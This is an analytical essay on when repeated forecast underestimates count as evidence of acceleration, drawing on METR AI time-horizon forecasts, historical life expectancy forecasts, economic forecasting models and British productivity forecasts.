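The reasons for a revision can be as informative as its size. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. That raises the assumed rate by 38 and 22 percent, which looks like case B.

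The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. METR's new version of the measure showed a faster trend than the old one, new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024, and the forecasters had looked again at the existing data. All three could be true even if progress did not speed up between the two forecasts. A new model that continues a two-year-old trend is evidence that the earlier estimate was too low.

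Changing the measure between two forecast origins can also change the assumed rate, even if nothing happens to AI. METR cautions in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It also cannot compare growth under the two versions of its measure over the whole period, because it did not re-estimate the models from before 2023.

### Rates taken from past averages

So far, B's forecaster has known the exact rate at the origin. Real forecasters usually have to average the rate over some past period, and in an accelerating series that average is out of date.

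Suppose the forecaster averages the rate over the last w years while it rises by c each year. The average equals the rate at the middle of that window, so it is ½cw below the rate at the origin. Over a lead time of h, this gap adds ½cwh to the error. Acceleration after the origin adds ½ch² as before, so the total is ½ch(h + w).

If the acceleration in case B had already been under way at the same rate before the origin, the measure would have stood at 84 two years before the origin. A two-year average would then give an assumed rate of 8, the same as in case A. The errors at one, two and three years would be 3, 8 and 15, each the sum of the case A and case B errors for that year. The accelerating path in the report's first table, where gains of 11, 12 and 13 follow a gain of 10, fits the same formula with c and w both equal to 1.

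The rate gap can therefore reflect past acceleration. The gap's share of the total error is w/(h + w). For a one-year forecast (h = 1) based on a ten-year average (w = 10), that is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The error would have been nearly as large if the acceleration had stopped on the day of the forecast. Such an error is good evidence that progress had sped up at some point, but it does little to show that progress was still speeding up.

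Fitting a straight line to the window, instead of starting from the latest value, also creates a level gap. If the series curves upwards, a least-squares line ends about cw²/12 below it, so past acceleration contributes to both gaps. The Economics Observatory notes that forecasts can fail systematically when a trend departs only gradually from earlier growth rates, as happened with productivity.

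The METR researcher whose January 2026 forecasts soon looked too low had to choose which period's trend to extend. According to Planned Obsolescence, time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the record of about five hours would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might have been faster.

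*METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that METR's original report had already suggested a faster pace, with time horizons doubling every three to five months since 2024, though this was based on only six data points. At one doubling every four months, a five-hour time horizon grows to about 40 hours in a year. The long-run average could therefore have been too low by a factor of two even if progress didn't accelerate after January.

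### What the inference needs

The equation shows what has to be true before someone can infer later acceleration from an error:

1. **An agreed scale.** The forecaster's constant rate and the claimed acceleration refer to the same measure on the same scale.
2. **A correct starting level.** The level gap is zero.
3. **An assumed rate equal to the rate at the origin.** The rate gap is zero.
4. **No selection of cases.** Nobody picked the forecasts, origins or measures because the forecasts fell short.

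If the first three assumptions hold, the whole error is A(h). Dividing it by h gives the average rate after the origin minus the rate at the origin. Apart from random shocks, a single positive error then means that progress sped up. If the assumptions hold again at each new origin and the forecasts still fall short, the rate must have risen repeatedly. This is the valid version of the argument from missed forecasts. It is a separate, statistical question how many errors are needed to rule out luck.

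Clements and Hendry impose a similar condition. They write that if the model correctly captures every shift before the forecast origin, a nonzero average error implies that a shift has occurred since.

The second and third assumptions don't need to hold exactly. The inference also works if the forecaster's starting level and assumed rate were both too high, because the outcome exceeded the forecast despite those errors. If B's forecaster had assumed 11 a year instead of 10, the errors would have been 0, 2 and 6. Acceleration would still have pushed the outcome above the forecast from the second year on. One can therefore recalculate the forecast with the highest starting level and the highest rate at the origin that the evidence allows, and check whether the outcome is still higher.

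The first and fourth assumptions are harder to check, because people can choose a measure after seeing the results. Forecasts of AI progress have also been too high on some measures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at data on how OpenAI uses AI for its own research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI completed there at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. Whichever measure matters more, anyone who counts only the forecasts that were too low leaves out the cases he describes.

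### What forecast errors add to the data

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule, such as extending the average of the last five years, needs only the series up to the date of the forecast. The error depends on that forecast and a later value from the same series. Anyone who has the series can therefore calculate every such error, so learning the errors should not change what they believe about acceleration.

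Clements and Hendry discuss a "naive" forecast in which the next change equals the last one. If a measure gained 10 last year and gains 12 this year, the forecast is short by 2, which is the increase in the yearly gain. This forecast falls short five years in a row exactly when the yearly gain rises five years in a row, so citing both as evidence of acceleration counts one fact twice.

The lead-time test is redundant in the same way. Adding the first and third points and subtracting twice the second cancels a straight-line forecast, so the calculation gives 2 for B's outcomes of 111, 124 and 139, just as it did for the errors. The test is useful when a forecaster has published errors without the underlying series, but otherwise one can measure the acceleration directly from the outcomes.

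Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did both with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extended the straight-line trend of the most capable models forward from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They say they chose the date because reasoning models were just arriving, which made it close to the worst time to extend the old trend.

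When they fitted two straight lines to the series itself, the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, with the break in April 2024. This fit estimates the size and date of the change, which the missed forecast did not. It also complicates the explanation, because the break came before September. On these estimates, a forecaster who still assumed the old rate in September would have been about 0.34 units too low a year later, even with no further speed-up. That is more than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

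However, the break is uncertain. On average, the same procedure found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated data sets that had none, and the ratio of the two rates, 1.95, was just below the paper's threshold of 2. Better measurement could reduce this uncertainty, but adding the missed forecast to the evidence would not, because the forecast comes from the same scores.

Errors from a fixed rule are useful for comparing methods. Farmer and Lafond forecast each technology using only its earlier data, which guards against overfitting. Epoch AI likewise judged its candidate curves for AI progress by how well each predicted data withheld from the fit. If an accelerating curve predicts better than a straight line, that is evidence of acceleration, though the errors are only a way of extracting evidence already in the series.

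### When human forecasts add something

Human forecasters do not always follow a fixed rule. Some know things that are not in the public series, and their forecasts can reveal part of that knowledge.

AI companies are an obvious case, because they test models long before releasing them. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own benchmark index. A document accompanying Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

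Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the Claude Mythos model and no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders find it hard to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

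An outsider's forecast of what the companies can do may therefore have a level gap and a rate gap that nobody outside can see. If someone with access to the internal results also forecasts a constant rate and underestimates progress, those gaps are less likely to be the cause, and the error is better evidence of later acceleration.

Access does not guarantee good judgment, though. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

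Human forecasts can also add information when no common series exists. Many AI forecasts concern separate milestones that share no unit, such as passing a particular exam or running a business unaided. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast such milestones and became an audit of the evidence for them. It concludes that the public evidence about a clearly defined milestone can still be too poor to support a forecast, and that even a large collection of scores may not measure one stable quantity.

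In that situation, the forecast dates can serve as a rough scale. A forecaster who expects three milestones in two, four and six years has judged how far away each one is, and a series of scores doesn't include that judgment. If progress is consistently 25 percent faster than the forecaster assumed, the milestones arrive after 1.6, 3.2 and 4.8 years, each 20 percent early. If progress starts at the assumed rate and accelerates as in case B, they arrive after about 1.7, 3.1 and 4.2 years, which is 15, 23 and 30 percent early. So when milestones arrive early by a growing share of the lead time, this suggests that progress is accelerating on the forecaster's own scale.

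This assumes that the forecaster judged the distances well. People tend to know least about the most distant milestones, and if they overestimate the difficulty of those milestones the most, the same pattern will appear even when progress is steady.

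## Steady progress with the rate set too low: life expectancy

Demographers underestimated gains in life expectancy for much of the twentieth century. Over the same period, the highest life expectancy in the world rose at a nearly constant pace, which makes this the clearest historical case of repeated underestimates without acceleration.

*Life expectancy* in a given year is the average age at which newborns would die if they faced that year's death rates throughout their lives. It summarises current death rates and does not predict how long those babies will live.

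Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, fitted a straight line to the highest national life expectancy for women at each date from 1840 to 2000. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it in 2000, at almost 85. The line rises by 0.243 years, or almost three months, per year and accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation. The record for men rose by 0.222 years per year.

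Life expectancy in individual countries rose less steadily than the record. American women were about ten years behind the record in 1900, less than one year behind in 1950 and about five years behind in 2000, so their life expectancy rose faster than the record in the first half of the century and more slowly in the second. Sanderson and Scherbov (2004), in *Putting Oeppen and Vaupel to Work*, found that the average for women in 14 countries with low death rates also rose almost linearly over 40 years, by 2.1 years per decade compared with 2.2 for the record. This suggests that the record's straight line doesn't come only from choosing the leading country each time.

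### The broken ceilings

While record life expectancy climbed, experts kept saying the rise would soon stop. In 1928, when US life expectancy was about 57, Louis Dublin used American data to estimate the lowest possible death rate at each age, and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where life expectancy for non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921.

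In 1990 Olshansky and two colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years on average without major breakthroughs in controlling ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. By Oeppen and Vaupel's count, the ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 lasted five years on average. (Dublin and Olshansky both set aside radical breakthroughs, so their limits were conditional, like the IEA's solar scenarios.)

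The United Nations built a maximum life expectancy into its population projections and kept raising it. The figures in the table come from Buettner (2020), in *World Population Prospects*.

| UN revision | Maximum for men | Maximum for women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1963 | 73.9 (both sexes) | 73.9 (both sexes) |
| 1973 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
| 1980 | 73.5 | 80 |
| 1988 | 82.5 | 87.5 |

On Oeppen and Vaupel's line, the highest national life expectancy for women in 1973 was about 77 or 78 years, roughly the maximum that the UN assumed in its revision that year. Between the 1973 and 1988 revisions, the UN raised its maximum for women by ten years, almost three times as fast as the actual record rose. Anyone who judged the pace of progress from these revisions would have wrongly concluded that it had sped up sharply. The UN extended its models to 92.5 years in the 2002 revision and adopted a statistical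 method for projecting life expectancy in 2012.

### Errors that look like acceleration

None of these forecasters assumed a constant rate, so premise 1 of the argument is false of them, as it was of Clauser's engineers. They expected gains to shrink and eventually stop. In the early and mid-1990s, official forecasters in all 13 European Union countries covered by one review also assumed that improvements would slow down, and ten set an ultimate limit. Oeppen and Vaupel cite this review in a longer version of their paper, which appears in the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's *Perspectives on Mortality Forecasting* (2006).

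Norway's official forecast of men's life expectancy in 2050 rose from 79 years in the 1993 edition to 87 in the 2018 edition, according to Keilman's *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy*. The forecast for women rose from 84.5 to 89. By 2018, men's life expectancy had already reached 81, two years above the 1993 forecast for 2050.

Sanderson and Scherbov reproduce a Norwegian forecast of women's life expectancy that starts in 2000. The table compares it with a hypothetical outcome in which women keep gaining 1.6 years per decade, their average from 1950 to 2000.

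| Year | Forecast | Steady progress | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0 |
| 2010 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 0.4 |
| 2020 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 1.2 |
| 2030 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 2.2 |
| 2040 | 84.4 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| 2050 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 |

All the errors are positive, and they grow faster than the lead time, as they would if progress had accelerated and the forecast had assumed a constant rate. The lead-time test from the previous section wrongly indicates acceleration here. Applied to the errors at 10, 30 and 50 years, it gives 0.4 + 5.0 − 2 × 2.2 = 1.0, but this positive result comes from the curve in the forecast, since the outcome is a straight line. Anyone using the test has to check first that the forecast assumed a constant rate.

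The actual outcome weakens the argument further. Norwegian women's life expectancy reached 84.85 years in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *National population projections*. It had risen by about 1.4 years per decade since 2000, slightly slower than before, yet the forecast for 2025 was still about a year too low. Life expectancy had already passed the level forecast for 2050.

### Was progress really constant?

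The demographer Ronald Lee examined the straight line in a chapter of the Swedish volume. He found that record life expectancy for women rose by 0.24 years per year from 1840 to 1900, 0.27 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.23 from 1950 to 2000. For men the pace fell from 0.26 to 0.15 after 1950. Lee also fitted a more flexible curve to the women's record, which implied that the pace more than doubled between 1840 and about 1925 and then dropped substantially. A 25-year moving average showed smaller changes, and he thought one could argue either for or against linearity.

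*Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* also disputes that life expectancy has risen in a straight line. It attributes the changes of pace to a shift in the source of progress, because the fight against heart disease brought slower gains than the earlier fight against infections. These criticisms weaken the claim that the pace was perfectly constant, but they give little support to the claim that it accelerated, because progress was slower after 1950 than before.

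Lee's comparison with death rates is a more serious problem. Steady medical progress could plausibly mean cutting death rates by the same percentage every year, but such cuts do not produce steady gains in life expectancy. Suppose 20 percent of babies die and each survivor can expect about 60 more years. Halving infant mortality to 10 percent adds about six years to life expectancy, while halving it again adds only three.

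Lee calculated the average percentage decline in Swedish women's death rates at each age from 1861 to 1961. He then simulated 200 years in which every rate fell at exactly its average pace. The rise in life expectancy slowed for a long time and became nearly linear only towards the end.

They become linear because of Gompertz's law, under which adult death rates rise by a roughly constant percentage, θ, with each year of age. Suppose that death rates at all these ages fall by a percentage ρ each calendar year. After one year, people of a given age face the death rates that people ρ/θ years younger faced before, so their remaining life expectancy rises by about ρ/θ years. If θ is 10 percent and ρ is 2 percent, the gain is 0.2 years per year.

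Until deaths among the young become rare, however, a straight line in life expectancy requires death rates to fall faster and faster at some ages. Lee points out that the decline at older ages did speed up, just as death rates among the young became too low to matter much. He also cites White's study of 21 industrial countries from 1955 to 1995, in which average life expectancy rose linearly while the decline in death rates accelerated.

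Whether progress was constant therefore depends on the scale. Dublin, the UN and Statistics Norway all made their forecasts in years of life, and on that scale the record did not accelerate, so the counterexample holds for them. It does not hold for forecasters who extend a steady percentage decline in death rates, as Lee and Lawrence Carter do in their widely used 1992 method. *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* (Waldron, 2005) describes a test of that method on American data with starting years from 1945 onwards. The method tended to predict too little gain, though its forecasts for 1998 were always within two years of actual life expectancy. Faster declines in death rates at older ages could well explain part of that shortfall.

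### Why forecasters set the rate too low

The largest early gains in life expectancy came from saving infants and children. Once few children die, little more can be gained this way, which was a reasonable argument for expecting a limit. But after 1950, the gains came mainly from older people living longer. The remaining life expectancy of Japanese women aged 65 rose from 13 years in 1950 to 22 around 2000, and their chance of living from 65 to 100 rose from less than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20.

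A forecasting method can also produce a slowdown even if the forecaster doesn't believe in a limit. Waldron reports this criticism of forecasts that project each cause of death separately. In such forecasts, the causes that decline most slowly make up a growing share of deaths, so the total declines more and more slowly. Suppose two causes each account for half of all deaths, and one falls by 3 percent a year while the other stays constant. Total deaths at first fall by 1.5 percent a year, but after 50 years they fall by only about 0.5 percent a year.

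Other forecasters expect progress to return to its long-run average. *Increasing life expectancy and the growing elderly population* (Brunborg, 2012) notes that Norwegian men's life expectancy temporarily declined in the 1950s and 1960s. The decline made their long-run average misleadingly low, at 1.2 years gained per decade from 1950 to 2000. Someone who extended that rate from 2000 would have predicted a life expectancy of about 78 years for 2018, three years too few. Men's progress had sped up, but much of the speed-up came before 2000, so the error is weak evidence of acceleration after the forecast.

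Relying on recent data instead of the long-run average can cause errors in both directions. Waldron compares successive forecasts by the trustees of US Social Security with actual life expectancy in 2000. Some of the errors, as outcome minus forecast, are:

| Forecast made in | Men: error (years) | Women: error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 | +2.6 | +3.9 |
| 1966 | +3.7 | +3.0 |
| 1974 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
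| 1980 | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 1985 | +0.1 | −1.8 |
| 1995 | +1.1 | −0.3 |

The error for men almost doubled between the 1952 and 1974 forecasts, even though the lead time fell from 48 years to 26. Waldron cites Olshansky's explanation that the trustees first assumed the slow progress of the 1950s and 1960s would continue, then in the early 1980s assumed the fast progress of the 1970s would continue. The second assumption made their forecasts for women too high.

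### Forecasts that are low on purpose

A forecaster may also choose a low number because errors in one direction cost more than errors in the other. Suppose that every year by which a forecast is too low costs a, and every year by which it is too high costs b. Raising the forecast slightly saves a if the outcome turns out to be higher, and costs b if it turns out to be lower. At the best forecast these two effects balance:

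a × P(outcome above forecast) = b × P(outcome below forecast)

The probability that the outcome falls below the best forecast is therefore a/(a + b). If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, this probability is one half and the best forecast is the median. If overestimates are three times as bad as underestimates, the probability is one quarter, and outcomes will exceed forecasts three times out of four.

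Suppose a forecaster expects life expectancy to be 85 in 25 years, with normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 2 years. If the penalty for each year of error is 1 when the forecast is too low and 3 when it is too high, the best forecast is about 83.65. That forecast is too low by 1.35 years on average, but its expected penalty is 2.5, compared with 3.2 for a forecast of 85.

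This forecaster understands progress correctly and has no reason to change the method after a run of underestimates. If the uncertainty grows in proportion to the lead time, the bias does too, and the errors look just like those from assuming too low a rate.

It is less clear that forecasting too high is the worse error for life expectancy. A pension fund runs short of money when people live longer than it expected, so a cautious fund would rather forecast too high. Unequal consequences of error can explain low official forecasts only if high ones are worse for the people who make or commission them. They might be worse for a government if a high forecast forced it to raise contributions now, while a low one left the problem to its successors.

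Oeppen and Vaupel come close to saying that someone lowered official forecasts of life expectancy to benefit politicians. They write that low forecasts "give politicians license to postpone painful adjustments" to pensions and medical care. But the fact that politicians benefit does not show that anyone lowered the forecasts for that reason.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests political bias. European agencies all expected slower gains, and the US trustees' forecasts since 1950 fell short by more than the Lee–Carter method's did. In 2004 the trustees forecast a life expectancy of 82.7 years for 2070, while demographers on two technical panels had recommended assumptions that implied 85.2 and 84.4.

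But the trustees' forecasts of women's life expectancy were too high for most of the 1980s and 1990s, which is hard to explain if they wanted to understate longevity. Low expectations were also common among people with no pension budget to protect. In a survey of experts from Canada, Mexico and the United States, actuaries and economists on average expected death rates to fall more slowly than demographers did, although only four demographers gave estimates. Dublin set his ceiling before Social Security existed. Waldron, who assembled much of this evidence, worked for the Social Security Administration. Shared professional habits seem a better explanation than political pressure, though pressure may have influenced forecasts in some agencies.

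### When gains slowed

After about 2010, gains slowed in several countries, and some optimistic forecasts turned out too high. US life expectancy peaked at just under 79 in 2014, stayed flat and then fell below 76.5 during the Covid pandemic, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Death Rates Fall Nationwide* (2026). By 2024 it had recovered to 79, only slightly above its peak a decade earlier. *US life expectancy on track to reach record high* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that it probably set another record in 2025, when the death rate was the lowest ever measured.

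In 2002, White extended the linear trend and forecast a US life expectancy of 83.3 years for 2030. To reach that, life expectancy would now have to rise by more than four years in the next six. The trustees had a reputation for excessive caution, but their 2004 forecast of 79.5 years for 2030 looks much closer.

Record life expectancy has also been rising more slowly. Life expectancy for Japanese women was about 87 in 2024, between two and three years higher than in 2000. At the old pace, it would have risen by nearly six years. It was still below the maximum of 88 that Olshansky and Carnes proposed for women in 2001, so that limit has already lasted much longer than the five-year average for such limits.

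Forecasts for whole generations also show a slowdown. INED, the French institute for demographic studies, describes a study in which life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, but by only two and a half to three and a half months from 1939 to 2000. Many people in the later group are still alive, so part of that slowdown is a forecast.

In 2023, life expectancy in Norway was only back at its 2019 level, according to Science Norway's *Life expectancy is increasing again* (2024). *Nasjonale befolkningsframskrivinger 2026* (Tømmerås, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), the latest official forecast, gives 85.8 years for men and 88.5 for women in 2050, both lower than in the 2018 edition. British actuaries, by contrast, raised their forecasts of life expectancy at age 65 by eight weeks for men and six for women after record-low mortality in 2025, according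 to *CMI predicts rise in life expectancy* (Briah, 2026).

Keilman had expected the Norwegian forecasts to keep rising. Successive forecasts of men's life expectancy in 2050 had risen by about a third of a year annually since 1993, and he extended that trend to get 97 years. He thought this was a bit high, but closer to the likely outcome than the official 87. To reach 97, men would have had to gain half a year of life expectancy every year from 2018, about twice the historical pace of record life expectancy. Some of the upward revisions had come from forecasters abandoning their ceiling in the 1990s, a change they could not repeat.

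## One past change and forecasters who learn slowly

Record life expectancy rose at a fairly steady pace while demographers kept expecting it to slow. A run of underestimates can also follow a real speed-up, but the speed-up may have happened only once, before most of the forecasts that fell short.

Suppose a measure has long gained 10 units a year, and from year 1 onwards it gains 14. Forecasters know the current level and assume that next year's gain will equal the average gain of the past ten years. In year 0 they assume 10, so their forecast for year 1 is 4 too low. A year later, the average of nine gains of 10 and one of 14 is 10.4, so the error is 3.6. The error then shrinks by 0.4 each year until it reaches zero in year 11. The rate changed only once, but ten forecasts in a row are too low, including nine made after the change.

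The table compares these errors with those from two other histories. In one, the measure jumps by 4 extra units in year 1 and then goes back to gaining 10 a year. In the other, the yearly gain starts rising in year 1, to 11, 12, 13 and so on.

| Forecast for year | Error: one-time speed-up | Error: jump in level | Error: continuing acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
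| 3 | 3.2 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 5.2 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.4 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

A jump in level causes underestimates only in forecasts made before it. Those forecasts are 4 too low for every date after the jump, but a forecaster who starts from the new level doesn't repeat the error. The later forecasts in the table are slightly too high because the unusual gain stays in the ten-year average. Forecasters who recognise the gain as a one-off can leave it out of the average and forecast correctly.

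Longer lead times make a one-time speed-up look more like acceleration. If the same forecasters look five years ahead, their errors for years 1 to 5 are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, because each forecast covers one more year at the new rate. Someone checking the record in year 5 would see steadily growing errors, although the pace had not changed since year 1. The errors then shrink by 2 a year, and the run of underestimates lasts 14 forecasts instead of ten. Ajeya Cotra ran a similar risk when she based AI forecasts on a doubling time averaged over 2019 to 2025.

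### Models that return to an old average

The old rate eventually drops out of a ten-year average, but it continues to affect the forecasts of many economic models. These models include a long-run average, or equilibrium, and predict that the economy will move part of the way back to it in each period. Clements and Hendry call unexpected changes in such averages and trends *location shifts* and identify them as the main cause of systematic forecast failure. Location shifts are one kind of *structural break*, a change in something that a model treats as constant.

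Suppose a model has an equilibrium gain of 10 units a year and closes half of the gap between the current gain and that equilibrium each year. Once the actual gain is 14, the model forecasts gains of 12, 11 and 10.5 for the next three years. The measure gains 14 each year, so after three years the forecast level is 8.5 too low. The following year the model starts from a gain of 14 again and produces the same three forecasts, with the same errors, and it would still do so after twenty years at the new rate.

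The one-year error is the share of the gap that the model closes times the size of the shift, here 0.5 × 4 = 2. Clements and Hendry show that in a larger system of equations, too, the average error one period after the shift is no smaller than the error in the period of the shift. Many forecasters are exposed to this problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of methods, lists several standard families of economic model that return to a long-run mean, and notes that their forecasts often contain large, systematic errors.

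One remedy is the naive forecast, which assumes the next gain will equal the last one. In the example, it misses by 4 the first time and has no error after that. The forecaster doesn't need to know what caused the change, because the latest gain already reflects it. But the latest gain also includes that year's random shock, which doubles the contribution of shocks to the variance of the error.

Clements and Hendry justify the naive rule on the grounds that most economic series do not keep accelerating. The rule can therefore help to interpret a run of misses. If its errors would have averaged zero after the first miss, a single change is enough to explain the run.

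### Slow reactions to news

Professional forecasters revise their forecasts every few months, so researchers can test whether they revise them enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, do this with a simple regression:

outcome − average forecast = c + β × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + unpredictable error

Both forecasts are for the same outcome, and the average is taken across forecasters. If forecasters use all the available information, β is zero, because nothing they knew at the time can predict their errors. If β is positive, the outcome tends to exceed the new forecast after they raise it, which means they did not raise it enough.

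Coibion and Gorodnichenko used forecasts of US inflation over the current and next three quarters, from the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1969 to 2010. They estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. So when the average forecast rose by 1 percentage point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 1.23 points.

The *sticky-information* model explains this by assuming that only some forecasters update in any given quarter. If a share λ of them do not update, the new average forecast is λ times the old one plus (1 − λ) times the fully informed one. Suppose news raises the fully informed forecast from 2 to 4 percent and λ is 0.55. The average forecast then rises by 0.9 points to 2.9 percent, which leaves it 1.1 points too low. The ratio of the remaining gap to the rise is λ/(1 − λ), which equals β. An estimate of 1.23 implies that λ is about 0.55 and that forecasters update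 every six to seven months on average. In a second model, everyone updates continuously but sees only noisy signals, and so gives new information less than half the weight it would warrant without the noise.

At this speed, forecasters would adjust to a one-time change fairly quickly. With λ at 0.55, only about 9 percent of the original gap remains after four quarterly updates. Updating this slowly could explain several quarters of underestimates, but not several decades. Forecasters also reacted faster after a few quarters of recession, and they showed little delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A gradual change in the pace of a technology is much harder to notice than a recession or a terrorist attack.

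A positive β does not prove that forecasters lack information. They may know that their forecast should be higher but raise it slowly so that clients hear a consistent story. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this would produce the same regression result, but they think it is unlikely to be the main explanation because they found similar results for consumers and for expectations inferred from financial markets. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Fuhrer found that individual forecasters also underreact to new information. This conflicts with both models, in which each person makes the best use of their information and only the group average is slow to adjust.

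The main limitation of using β to infer acceleration is that it can be positive whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up. In the first table, forecasters in both cases keep raising their assumed rate and still underestimate progress, but their errors shrink only in the case where progress sped up once.

### Learning that looks like bias

Forecasters can err in the same direction for a long time even if they use their information as well as possible. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) argue in *Learning about the Long Run* that professional forecasters do not know the process that generates the data and have to learn about it from experience. They doubt that slow or noisy information explains the errors, since professionals pay constant attention and know the relevant data precisely.

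Forecasters who learn well can still look biased. Suppose yearly gains vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4. Forecasters think there is a 10 percent chance that the average gain has risen from 10 to 14 and a 90 percent chance that it is still 10, so they forecast a gain of 10.4. The average has in fact risen, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the measure gains exactly 14 every year. Under Bayes' rule, each such year multiplies the forecasters' odds that the average has risen by about 1.65.

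| Years of gains of 14 | Probability that the rate has risen | Assumed rate | Next error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 15% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 33% | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 58% | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 94% | 13.8 | 0.2 |

These errors look much like those of the forecasters who used a ten-year average, but these forecasters made no mistake. Their forecasts look biased only to someone who already knows that the rate rose. In nine cases out of ten the rate would not have risen, and the first forecast would have been too high by 0.4 on average, so the average first error over all the cases is 0.1 × 3.6 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.

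In slides from 2022, Farmer and colleagues present a similar argument from a paper by Cieslak. Even if a pattern predicts past errors, people may not have been able to find it and correct for it at the time. An economist can test a correction using only the data available then, but has usually chosen that correction knowing what happened later.

Unlike biased forecasters, forecasters in simple learning models learn too fast to explain errors that persist for decades. Farmer and colleagues argue that some features of the data are very hard to learn, especially slow movements over long periods. Forty years of data contain only two separate twenty-year periods, so they provide little evidence about swings that last that long. In their model, people learning about these features make errors that are biased, resemble their previous errors and can be predicted from forecast revisions. They show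 this for forecasts of US interest rates from 1980 to 2019 and for the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth from 1976 to 2019.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko considered learning and found two reasons to doubt it. If forecasters use different models, those with better models should consistently beat the average, but they do not. The best forecasters in one period are also no more likely than others to be the best in the next. Both objections concern differences between forecasters, so all forecasters could still be uncertain about the same thing. Coibion and Gorodnichenko also accept that models matter more for forecasts several years ahead, which are the most relevant to technological progress.

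### British productivity after 2008

Official forecasts of British productivity had the same problem in reverse and were too high for more than a decade. Output per hour grew by around 2.5 percent a year in the 35 years to 2008, according to Prospect's *Productivity growth*. It fell during the financial crisis and then grew by less than 0.5 percent a year in the mid-2010s.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has produced the UK's official forecasts since 2010, kept expecting productivity growth to recover. Over the ten years to 2025, it lowered its medium-term assumption from about 2.2 percent to 1¼ percent, according to its *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). The largest single cut, 0.6 percentage points in November 2017, came when the OBR decided to give more weight to growth since the financial crisis, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Trend setters*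 (2025). In November 2025 the OBR cut its forecast again, to 0.7 percent for 2026 and 1.0 percent for 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*).

Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, attribute the errors to a model that kept returning to the pre-crisis trend. The OBR inherited a large model that the Treasury first developed in the 1970s. A shift in the economy can change many of the model's equations at once, and it can take years to collect enough data to work out which ones changed and by how much.

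One lasting drop in productivity growth around the crisis fits the data much better than a steady deceleration since 2008. Growth averaged 0.4 percent a year between 2010 and 2024, according to the data available until September 2026. If it had been falling steadily from 2.5 percent in 2008, it would have had to fall by about 0.2 points every year to produce that average. It would have been about 0.9 percent in 2015 and about −1 percent in 2024. But growth was already below 0.5 percent in the mid-2010s, and the OBR put trend growth in 2024 at 0.3 percent.

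The forecasters were slow to recognise the drop. By about 2019, a ten-year average would have contained only years after the crisis, yet in early 2025 the OBR still assumed growth about three times the recorded average since 2010. In 2011, though, a forecaster had good reason to expect a recovery. Mainly Macro (2017), a blog on macroeconomics, defended the OBR by pointing out that the British economy had recovered from its downturns in the 50 years before the crisis. This defence gets weaker with each year that growth does not recover.

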